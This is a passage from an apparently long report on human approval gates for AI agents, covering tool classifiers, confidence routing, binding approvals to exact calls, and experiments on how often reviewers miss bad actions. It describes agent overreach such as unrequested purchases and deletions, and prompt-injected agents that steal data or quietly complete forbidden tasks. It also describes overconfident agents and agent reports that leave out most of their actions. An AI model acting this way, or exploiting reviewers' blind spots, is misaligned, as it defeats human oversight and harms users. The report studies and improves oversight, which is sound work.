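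The model's full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69.0% of those 100 unseen tools. The main action matched for 90.0%, a more lenient measure that ignores missing or extra secondary labels. On all 120 tools, the model's labels matched exactly for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for a keyword search, although that comparison includes the 20 tools used to refine the model's instructions.

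Yan also estimated that, for a user who had set a "never" rule, the classifier would fail to stop 14% of the tools the rule should block and would wrongly stop 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Most of the errors remained because the classifier had made them with high confidence. When it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels from one run to the next. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

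Even a perfect classifier of this kind can't tell what a particular call will do, because it judges only what the tool can do. The description of `execute_sql` is the same whether the command deletes one test account or the whole customer table. `send_email` looks equally harmless whether the agent is writing to a colleague or to 5,000 clients. The human annotators also saw only the descriptions, so 90% agreement doesn't mean the model predicted the effects of 90% of calls. A company can use the category to decide which calls to examine more closely, but it still needs to check the arguments.

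People also find it hard to classify consequences. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a reviewer rated 148 tools on a five-class reversibility scale, and only 75 of the ratings matched the draft classification. The differences came partly from unstated assumptions, such as who could repair the damage and whether an outsider might already have seen the result. The figure is only a rough guide to human disagreement, because there was one reviewer, who mostly approved an AI's suggestions in batches.

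### Routing by a model's judgement

An agent could state how confident it is and send its doubtful actions to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) arrives at the same threshold as Chow's rule, assuming that the agent's confidence is accurate and the person is always right. Under that threshold, the agent should ask about the refund email whenever it is less than 99.85% sure. An agent that overstates its confidence by one percentage point can then end up sending almost nothing for review.

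The errors that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured were often much larger. They tested eight older models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan or remove a comment. Models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The models also differed in how readily they asked for help. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when its accuracy was about 53%, while Llama 4 Maverick reached that point only at about 92%. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore change how many actions it reviews, even if its rules stay the same.

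Approval decisions often come in the middle of a task, when an agent's stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether the task will succeed. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to state their confidence at each step of long research tasks and measured how well it separated successful runs from failed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Confidence at the last step scored 0.85, but halfway through, no signal they tried averaged above 0.60. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so early confidence was only weakly related to the outcome.

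Training can make an agent's stated confidence more informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the eventual result, and the model's score on the same scale rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence was consistently too high but still useful for ranking. A company could reasonably use stated confidence to put the most doubtful requests at the top of a reviewer's queue. It is much less suitable for deciding which actions skip the queue, because an agent that wrongly believes `'%test%'` matches only test accounts has no reason to report doubt.

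A second model can check an action that it did not choose. It reads the user's request and the proposed call, then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. Unlike a fixed rule, it can detect when nobody asked for the action. In preparation for Yan's user study, a model reviewed 18 simulated actions. It referred all seven cases of overreach to the user, along with three actions that the task required. Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code also relies on model review. A later section compares model reviewers with people.

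The second model may still miss the same problems as the agent, and instructions hidden in the text it reads can also mislead it. Michael and Roesner add that the automatic reviewers in commercial agents gave users little insight or control. A company can limit these risks by letting the second model add reviews but never waive one that a fixed rule requires. The same precaution makes sense for routers trained on past approvals, which may learn a reviewer's mistakes.

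### Rules for the two examples

These rules combine tools, arguments and consequences. The limits are invented.

| Tool | Condition | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | An outside recipient's address is not on the order | Never |
| `send_email` | The subject or body mentions a refund or other payment | Ask the support lead |
| `send_email` | Every recipient works for the company | Allow |
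| `execute_sql` | `DELETE` or `UPDATE` has no condition or matches more than 1,000 rows | Never |
| `execute_sql` | `DELETE` or `UPDATE` matches 1,000 rows or fewer | Ask the owner of the customer table |
| `execute_sql` | The query only reads, and returns no private data | Allow |
| Any tool | No other rule applies, or a check fails to run | Ask |

The £240 email goes to the support lead and the 312-row deletion to the table's owner. An email to a colleague about a refund matches both an "ask" rule and an "allow" rule. In Yan's system the most restrictive rule applies, so the email waits for review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a different order, in which the software applies the "never" rules, then the "allow" rules, and sends whatever remains to a person, so the same email would go out unreviewed. A company should therefore decide how its rules combine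 before it relies on any one of them.

### Choosing the reviewer and setting a deadline

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises organisations to name the person or role that owns each decision, since otherwise nobody is accountable for it. The support lead is a natural choice to approve the email because she knows the refund policy. The deletion is harder to assign because the employee who requested it may not be able to read SQL, while a database administrator may not know which accounts are real. The company could ask both. Cloudflare's sample code for multiple approvals rejects a second approval from the same person, so one colleague can't fill both roles.

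Reviewers need enough information to decide. AWS recommends giving them a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds the available options, the reason the software couldn't decide, and what will make the run resume. But for cybersecurity work, OpenAI says the reviewer should see the exact action and only the context needed to evaluate it.

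LangChain's software will wait forever for the reviewer's answer unless the developer sets a time limit. Cloudflare's examples send a reminder after 4 hours, escalate to a manager after 24 hours and time out after 7 days. A refund email would need shorter times because a client is waiting.

If the deadline passes, AWS suggests handing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security system for agents, blocks the call and logs the event. OpenAI gives the same advice for cybersecurity work. Refusing by default suits the deletion, since the test accounts can stay in the table another day. For the email, the company might have the agent send a standard acknowledgement that promises nothing, and keep the refund on hold. The software should not treat silence as approval in either case, because actions would then run without review whenever the reviewer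 was unavailable.

Long waits often mean that reviewers have too many requests. Even a rule that sends only 5% of actions to a person produces 500 requests a day if agents take 10,000 actions, which is almost 17 hours of work at two minutes per request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

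Batching can also reduce the reviewer's load. Chi suggests that an agent about to send 217 emails should make one approval request, showing three samples and a link to the full list. A reviewer would easily spot a wrong mailing list in that format but would probably miss an error in a single email. If one of the 217 promises the wrong refund, a random sample of three has only a 1.4% chance of including it. Batching works best when the items are nearly identical and the main risk is in something they share.

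When one model turn produces several tool calls that need review, LangChain by default groups them and expects the answers in the same order. If an application reorders the answers, an approval meant for an email could go to a deletion. For new agents, LangChain now recommends a newer mode in which each answer refers to its call by a unique identifier.

### Approving one exact action

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes between approving a tool and approving a call. A reviewer who approves an email tool lets the agent send the next email whatever it says, while a reviewer who approves a call allows only the email they read. Santos-Grueiro reports that three deployed agent products sometimes ran a different action from the one a person had approved.

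To bind an approval to a call, the software can compute a fingerprint of the tool's name and all its arguments when the reviewer approves. It computes the fingerprint again just before execution and refuses to run the call if the two differ. Santos-Grueiro found that OpenAI's kit similarly ties each decision to the call's identifier and arguments. In the versions Santos-Grueiro examined, LangChain's kit and OpenHands, a kit for coding agents, did not recheck the approval or outside data when the tool ran. If the agent changes the refund from £240 to £420, the support lead has to approve the new email. If she makes that change herself, the software should run her edited version.

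A fingerprint of the arguments isn't enough for the deletion, because the rows that the command matches can change after approval. Suppose the owner of the customer table looks through the 312 matching rows at noon, finds only test accounts and approves the command, which the company will run that evening. In the afternoon the marketing team imports 41 customers who entered a competition, all with "contest" in their addresses, so the command now matches 353 rows. The command's text hasn't changed, so the fingerprint still matches, and the software deletes 41 customers whom the reviewer never saw.

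Comparing the row count at approval with the count at execution would catch this, but not a case in which five customer accounts had replaced five test accounts. A safer approach is to save the identifiers of the 312 rows and delete only those. Even then, somebody may have turned one of the test accounts into a real customer's account during the afternoon, so the software should also check that none of the listed rows has changed. It has to run the checks and the deletion in a single database transaction, with the rows locked, or the data could change between them. If any check fails, the software cancels the transaction and sends the reviewer a new request.

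The facts behind the email can also change while the draft waits. A colleague may refund the client by phone, or the client may ask for a replacement. LangChain advises developers to reread facts such as prices and policies after a long pause, and to confirm that permission still holds if somebody could have withdrawn it. The approval should also work only once, because an automatic retry after a network error could otherwise send the client the same promise twice.

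Santos-Grueiro combines these checks in a gate that runs at the moment of the write. It requires a current approval for the exact action and confirms that the facts behind that approval still hold. All the evidence must belong to the same approval, so a valid approval for the old list of rows can't be combined with a withdrawn approval for the new list to permit the write. In tests with LangChain's kit, the gate refused 28 writes that the kit's normal path had carried out without valid permission. In separate timing tests, it added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

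The company still has to decide which facts should cancel an approval if they change. If any change to the client's record cancels it, the support lead will have to review the same email again when the client updates a phone number, which wastes her time. If the list is too short, the gate will pass an action that is no longer justified. For example, a change to the refund policy at noon won't stop the £240 email at one o'clock unless someone has set the software to check the policy.

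## Experiments on whether reviewers catch bad actions

An approval gate fails when the reviewer approves a bad action, even if the software paused the right action for review and ran exactly what was approved. Workplace records seldom show how often this happens, but researchers can measure it in experiments by planting bad actions and counting how many the reviewers stop. In most of these experiments, the catch rate is far below the near-perfect rate that much deployment advice assumes.

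### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through one simulated day. The assistant sorted an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied the travel plans. The assigned tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for. Participants saw plain descriptions of the actions, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

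One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model handled some actions and passed the rest to the participants. The third group first set standing rules for Yan's four categories of action, then approved or refused the actions those rules marked "ask". The table shows how often people approved the overreach when the software asked them.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action (34 people) | Automated review (44 people) | Standing rules (35 people) |
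|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
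| All seven | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

People who decided on every action caught just under 60% of the bad actions. They also refused about 6% of the actions that the tasks required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

The phone call to the airport accounts for 30 of this group's 96 approvals. Nobody had requested it, but many people would probably welcome it. Without the call, the unsafe approval rate drops to 32.4%. Participants may also have approved the other actions by choice rather than by mistake, since Yan counted anything beyond the assigned task as overreach, whether or not the participant liked it. For example, someone may have decided that the insurance was worth $12.

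Some approvals contradicted what people had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the later requests concerned overreach that the same person had said the assistant should never carry out, and participants approved 24 of these requests. Yan did not ask why, so these people may have changed their minds or not thought carefully about the request.

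### What the model and the rules decided

The automated review in Yan's experiment could allow an action or pass it to the participant, but could not block it. Yan ran the review once before the experiment and gave everyone in the group the same results. The model passed participants all seven cases of overreach and three required actions (booking a $35 ride, moving a promotional email to the trash and deleting a duplicate itinerary). It allowed the other eight actions, all required, such as searching the inbox and adding the trip to the calendar.

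People therefore made every decision about overreach in this group too, and the 46.1% is their unsafe approval rate, not the model's. The model handled most of the routine requests, so overreach made up seven of the 10 requests people saw, compared with seven of 18 in the group that decided everything. This did not make them noticeably more selective. Their approval rate was slightly higher, but the study was too small to distinguish the difference from chance.

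Standing rules gave the weakest protection. Under them, 148 of 245 cases of overreach (60.4%) went ahead, counting both actions that ran automatically and those people approved. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan found that the group using standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

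Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, "never" rules blocked only 31 cases of overreach and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants had to decide on another 199, and they approved 133 of those. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule there would have blocked two cases of overreach without interfering with any required action, but participants could not know that when they set their rules.

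The rules blocked so little by themselves because so many people chose "ask", but that doesn't explain why people then approved two-thirds of the requests. People who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests about it, which may account for some of the difference. It can't account for all of it, because the 60.4% includes everyone in the group. Perhaps a request seemed safer to people who had already set rules for the assistant, but the experiment did not test this. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements.

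Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the gap with the group that decided everything was larger, at 25.0 points. A more serious limit is that participants spent only about 11 minutes on a scripted day, with no real money, messages or files at risk.

### Programmers and silent defects

A program that breaks its stated requirements is wrong, whereas whether an assistant should buy travel insurance is partly a matter of taste. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote each function directly into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Before they handed it in, the code had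 to pass automatic checks, which the instructions described as covering only basic functionality.

In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. For example, one function that calculated what a member owed ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

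Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39.4%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had found the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to find their mistakes.

They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Careful checking and repairing a defect both take time, so these figures don't show that five more minutes would have prevented the misses.

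Few people skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt progressed:

| Stage | Silent-defect tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Handed in with a usable result | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The examination produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
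| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. They failed most often when choosing what to examine. In 23 cases they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own code. A useful test of the billing function would have been a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Five participants saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

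This task was harder than an approval decision in one respect, because a reviewer can refuse an action without knowing how to repair it. If recognising a defect had been enough, participants would have caught about 32 of the 71, or 45%. Participants in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had the same catch rate, approving 55.0% of unsafe proposals shown in a conventional approval prompt. The match is partly coincidence, because the results of *Looks Fine to Me* depended heavily on the defect. Its participants resolved 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in the hardest task.

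A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with failing checks, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came between. The first result comes from only 12 people and the second from only six, and the tasks differed in difficulty. The gap remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Across the whole experiment, participants did no better after their first visible failure than before it.

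Participants improved from 27.8% in the first half to 51.4% in the second, after the researchers showed them which of their first three solutions were wrong. They were no more likely to check beyond the compulsory tests, but they chose more relevant things to examine and understood the results better. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Someone who approves refund emails rarely learns of a mistake so promptly and reliably.

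### Agents under an attacker's control

Unlike Yan's assistant and the coding agent, an attacker who controls an agent has a reason to hide the agent's actions. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a malicious email led the agent to collect personal information from other messages, send it to the attacker and delete the evidence. In another, a travel agent added $10 to the price of a competing ride so that the user would choose the attacker's service.

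Each person completed three of nine tasks and then said whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

- With a single notice about possible risks at the start, 8.6% noticed.
- With a reminder beside every reply from the agent, 20.0% noticed.
- With an alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious, 25.0% noticed.

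Far fewer participants understood what had happened. With only the opening notice, 2.7% correctly described the problem. Participants rated a medical task the most dangerous of the nine tasks, but only 7.3% noticed the attack in it.

The exact percentages are doubtful. Li and colleagues describe 8.6% as a share of participants, but elsewhere they report that 85 of the 303, or 28%, noticed an attack. The lower figures may be shares of tasks rather than people. They also give the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 when describing the method, but as 183, 60 and 60 in the results.

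These figures also don't measure how often reviewers at an approval gate would catch an attack, because participants reported afterwards what they had noticed and did not have to approve the attacker's email before it went out. A gate that showed the email's recipient and text might have exposed the theft. It would have helped less in the travel task, where the request would be for an ordinary booking and the false price would be in the comparison that led to it. Li and colleagues' results are better evidence that people busy with a task seldom discover an attack on their own.

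### Watching an agent use a screen

Agents that operate websites by clicking and typing can fall for dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of these designs on 22 people. Each person completed eight tasks alone and oversaw eight recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent. Letting a recording play on counted as approval, and skipping the rest as refusal.

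People generally avoided more manipulation when they oversaw the agent than when they worked alone:

| Manipulative design | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

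Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped with 14 of the 16 designs, but their full table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Each percentage is based on around 11 people, so one person's choice can move a result by about nine percentage points.

The overseers were also responsible for only part of the improvement. Tang and colleagues had chosen Operator because it avoided more manipulation than the other five agents they tested, so some of the safe outcomes were due to the agent. People often stopped a recording because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, so they could avoid a manipulation they had not recognised.

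Overseeing an agent made people less likely to notice manipulation on the page. They reported noticing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said. A reviewer who judges one proposed email or command may have the same difficulty, because the request draws attention to what the agent chose and away from what it overlooked.

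People also miss errors when they can intervene at any time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise a browser agent on three tasks at once. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and try again. Of the attempts that ran to completion, person and agent together got these wrong:

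- 1 of 9 attempts to put a particular pizza in an online basket
- 5 of 10 attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site
- 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes

In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added, but the basket contained only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to part of the list, an omission that is easy to miss in a record of its actions. One participant noticed an error and considered it acceptable, so not every wrong result was due to a participant missing an error.

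An agent's closing summary would have given reviewers even less to judge by. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' reports with records of their work and found that the reports mentioned only about one action in eleven.

### Older research that predicts these misses

Psychologists and engineers studied similar failures long before language models existed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 essay "Ironies of automation" that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need when the machine fails. A support lead who writes refund replies every day knows which promises cause trouble. After a year of approving an agent's drafts, she may be worse at spotting them, although her job now depends on it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure such a loss. But in interviews that Dissanayake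 and colleagues held before their main study, one regular AI user complained that "my coding skills are getting rusty".

Automation bias acts faster, and people monitor a system less closely once it has proved reliable. One participant in Li and colleagues' study said, "I only checked the first few things if they matched." Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A reviewer of the `DELETE` command might see that the agent looked up the table, counted the rows and included a condition, and so conclude that it had selected the right rows.

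Attention also declines over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. This decline affects even willing and capable observers, so telling reviewers to concentrate is unlikely to remove it.

The agent experiments probably understate this problem because they were short. Yan's participants spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions, and Li and colleagues' whole session took about 40 minutes. A reviewer with a full day's queue has far more time to lose concentration. Long sessions can also increase false alarms. In a study that Mou and colleagues cite, radiologists wrongly flagged more healthy patients as the morning went on.

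### When bad actions are rare

In visual search tasks modelled on baggage screening, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that observers missed a much larger share of targets when 1% of images contained one than when half did. Much of the effect arose because people need stronger evidence to report a target when targets are rare. They may also stop looking sooner.

The agent experiments contained a much higher share of bad cases than most workplaces would. Overreach made up 39% of Yan's actions, four of the six functions in *Looks Fine to Me* were defective, and every task in Li and colleagues' study involved an attack. Hossain and colleagues made half of their proposals malicious, and they warn that professional reviewers who rarely see violations may behave differently. In the invented examples used earlier for the cost rule, only 2% of the emails and 0.1% of the deletions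 were harmful.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every proposal arouses some degree of suspicion, which varies from case to case along a bell curve, and that the reviewer refuses any proposal above a certain threshold. Bad proposals arouse more suspicion on average. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ and describes how well the reviewer can tell good from bad. Yan's participants who decided on every action stopped 59.7% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, which gives:

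d′ = z(0.597) + z(0.941) ≈ 0.25 + 1.56 = 1.81

Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. If bad proposals become rare, the reviewer might raise the threshold for refusing until they refuse only 1% of good ones. The catch rate would then fall from about 60% to about 30%, even though the reviewer can tell good from bad just as well as before (d′ is unchanged).

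At a catch rate of 30%, reviewing the invented refund emails would still be worthwhile, since it would prevent about $12 of loss per email and cost a little over $3. But the company would lose about $2 on each email, compared with a gain of about $3 at a catch rate of 45%, so it would no longer have good reason to let the agent write them.

The 30% is an illustration, not a prediction, because the calculation treats Yan's seven cases of overreach as alike, though they differed greatly in how objectionable they were. Reading a request also differs from searching a crowded image, since a reviewer can stop and look up the order. None of these experiments varied the share of bad proposals, so the size of the effect at an approval gate is unknown. Until someone measures it, a company whose agent seldom errs should assume that these catch rates are probably too high for its own reviewers, unless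 the reviewers' knowledge or the stakes make them more careful.

### The case for human reviewers

A reviewer who knows the subject may do considerably better than average. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects in Python code, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increase with Python skill was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

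Li and colleagues found no such advantage for technical professionals. With only the opening notice, 6.8% of them noticed an attack, compared with 9.6% of other participants. None of the professionals noticed when a coding agent recommended a malicious software package. This is compatible with the earlier result if expertise helps mainly with the question the expert is trying to answer. Programmers use their knowledge of programming to test whether a function handles refunds, but when they ask an agent how to install a package, they may never consider whether somebody has tampered with its instructions.

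A company should therefore choose reviewers for what they know about the action under review. The support lead can compare a promised refund with a policy she uses every day. Most participants in these experiments lacked that kind of knowledge. Yan's participants did not own the timesheet that the assistant wanted to delete, so they could not remember whether they still needed it, and the money for the lounge pass was imaginary.

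Real consequences might also make people more careful. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks had felt unimportant and said, "For a high-stakes task, I would check more." Such statements are weak evidence of what people would do, as the medical task in Li and colleagues' study suggests. Still, a simulated email cannot reproduce the worry of sending a client a wrong promise and having to face them the next day. But real work can also weaken attention, and code reviewers get used to approving an agent's work.

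Imperfect reviewers can still prevent a lot of harm. Without a reviewer, all seven of the assistant's unrequested actions would have run. Yan's participants stopped about 60% of them and refused few useful actions.

These results are weaker evidence about the `DELETE` command, because no participant had to judge which rows a database command would remove. The closest comparison is the code with silent defects, which also looked plausible and passed the automatic checks. People caught those defects mainly when they thought of the right test. For the `DELETE` command, which matches every address containing "test", the right test is to look through the 312 addresses for any that belong to a customer.

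## How the reviewer's screen and working conditions change the result

A reviewer is much more likely to look through the 312 addresses if the approval screen shows them, but most approval screens wouldn't. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that approval requests in 15 agent systems mostly concern a single command or call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging files, the prompt had shown the user a command but not its effect. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

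### An acceptable email that completes a forbidden task

Sometimes a reviewer can't judge an action even when shown exactly what it is. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

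Suppose an agent asks to email an auditor a file containing information the user wanted to withhold. The request looks routine because the agent has permission to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to connect the attachment with a step the agent took earlier and with the user's original instruction.

Hossain and colleagues built a screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes this connection for the reviewer. They compared it with three simpler screens:

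- The **short prompt** briefly describes the action.
- The **exact-arguments screen** adds the tool's actual inputs, such as the file and recipient.
- The **full log** adds the user's original instruction and every recorded event in time order.
- The **ledger** contains the same facts as the log but arranges them around the action's consequence. It quotes the instruction, lists the exact action and states the combined effect just above the decision buttons, with links to the events behind it.

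In the invoice case, the ledger's statement begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," followed by a note that the proposed email would send this file to the auditor. The reviewer has to decide whether that breaks the instruction.

### What the four screens achieved

Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each screen. Each person judged 12 proposals, six of them malicious, which gave 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and took the agent up to 12 steps.

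| | Short prompt | Exact arguments | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate proposals approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension accuracy | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload rating (higher is more demanding) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

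Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The unsafe approval rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when the ledger rearranged the same facts.

It is uncertain whether the ledger improves on the log. Participants made 39 unsafe approvals out of 120 with the log and 29 out of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may help a great deal, make no difference or do slight harm. With only 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful or careless participants could account for the gap. The evidence for showing more than a short prompt is much stronger, because an interval of similar width around the 30.8-point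 gap between the short prompt and the ledger would be far from zero.

The ledger seemed most useful in long tasks. In 12-step tasks, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe proposals with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files before reaching the file in the request.

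This experiment also used correct statements, whereas a working system has to produce them itself. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software, which tracks where each file's contents came from, detected 107 of 120 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 acceptable actions. When some of the agent's activity went unrecorded, the software detected only 63.8% of the violations that were spread over several steps, down from 86.2%. A reviewer who trusts a confidently worded but incomplete statement could do worse than one who has to read the log, but the experiment did not test this.

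### The price of a fuller screen

If a company's agents make 400 proposals a day, reviewers working at the median speed would spend about 1.8 hours a day with the short prompt and 3.7 hours with the ledger. The real totals would probably be higher, because a few very long decisions raise the average more than the median. Reviewers would also reject more good proposals with the ledger, where the false rejection rate was 14.2%, compared with 8.3% for the short prompt.

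The cost rule shows when the ledger is worth using. Suppose all 400 proposals are refund emails with the invented figures used earlier: 2% are harmful, each harmful one costs $2,000, and each wrong refusal costs $20. Reviewers would stop an average of 3.6 of the eight harmful emails with the short prompt and 6.1 with the ledger. The ledger would therefore prevent about $4,900 more in losses a day. But reviewers would also spend nearly two more hours and wrongly refuse about 23 more emails, and those refusals would cost about $460.

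The ledger is clearly the better choice at those stakes. But if a harmful email cost less than about $185, the extra refusals alone would cancel the benefit. A company could reasonably keep a short prompt for reversible actions whose mistakes cost little and use the fuller screen for the rest.

The calculation overstates how well both screens work, because reviewers would probably miss a larger share of malicious proposals when only 2% are malicious than in an experiment where half were. In Wolfe's search experiments, misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets became rare, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

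### Faster checks and false confidence

A screen can make reviewers faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors. After the study with the pizza order and the aquarium passes, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarise a browser agent's work. Twelve employees of a technology company, eight of whom had taken part before, reviewed finished research tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

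| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Average time, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's main steps | 39% | 391 s |
| Text with links to supporting screenshots | 52% | 390 s |
| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 s |

Each summary came with different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions, which the earlier study suggests are easy to miss. Only two of the 12 participants in that study noticed the agent had assumed that the family visiting the Seattle Aquarium lived outside Washington State, which affected the ticket price.

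Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with this interface and half with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

With the new interface, people who recognised a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds, compared with 271 before. Overall accuracy was 77%, up from 73%. But the published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two fewer correct answers.

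When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the old one. The study had so few participants that the gains in speed and confidence are imprecise, and the interval for speed includes no effect. Still, a company that judged the new interface by speed and reviewer confidence would have considered it a success.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the screen showed a tick. The ledger shows recorded events without a verdict, and confidence matched accuracy slightly better among its users than among people using the log. The two experiments differ too much to show that the ticks caused the problem. Still,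 a designer should leave out any tick based only on the agent's claim.

### Remedies beyond the screen

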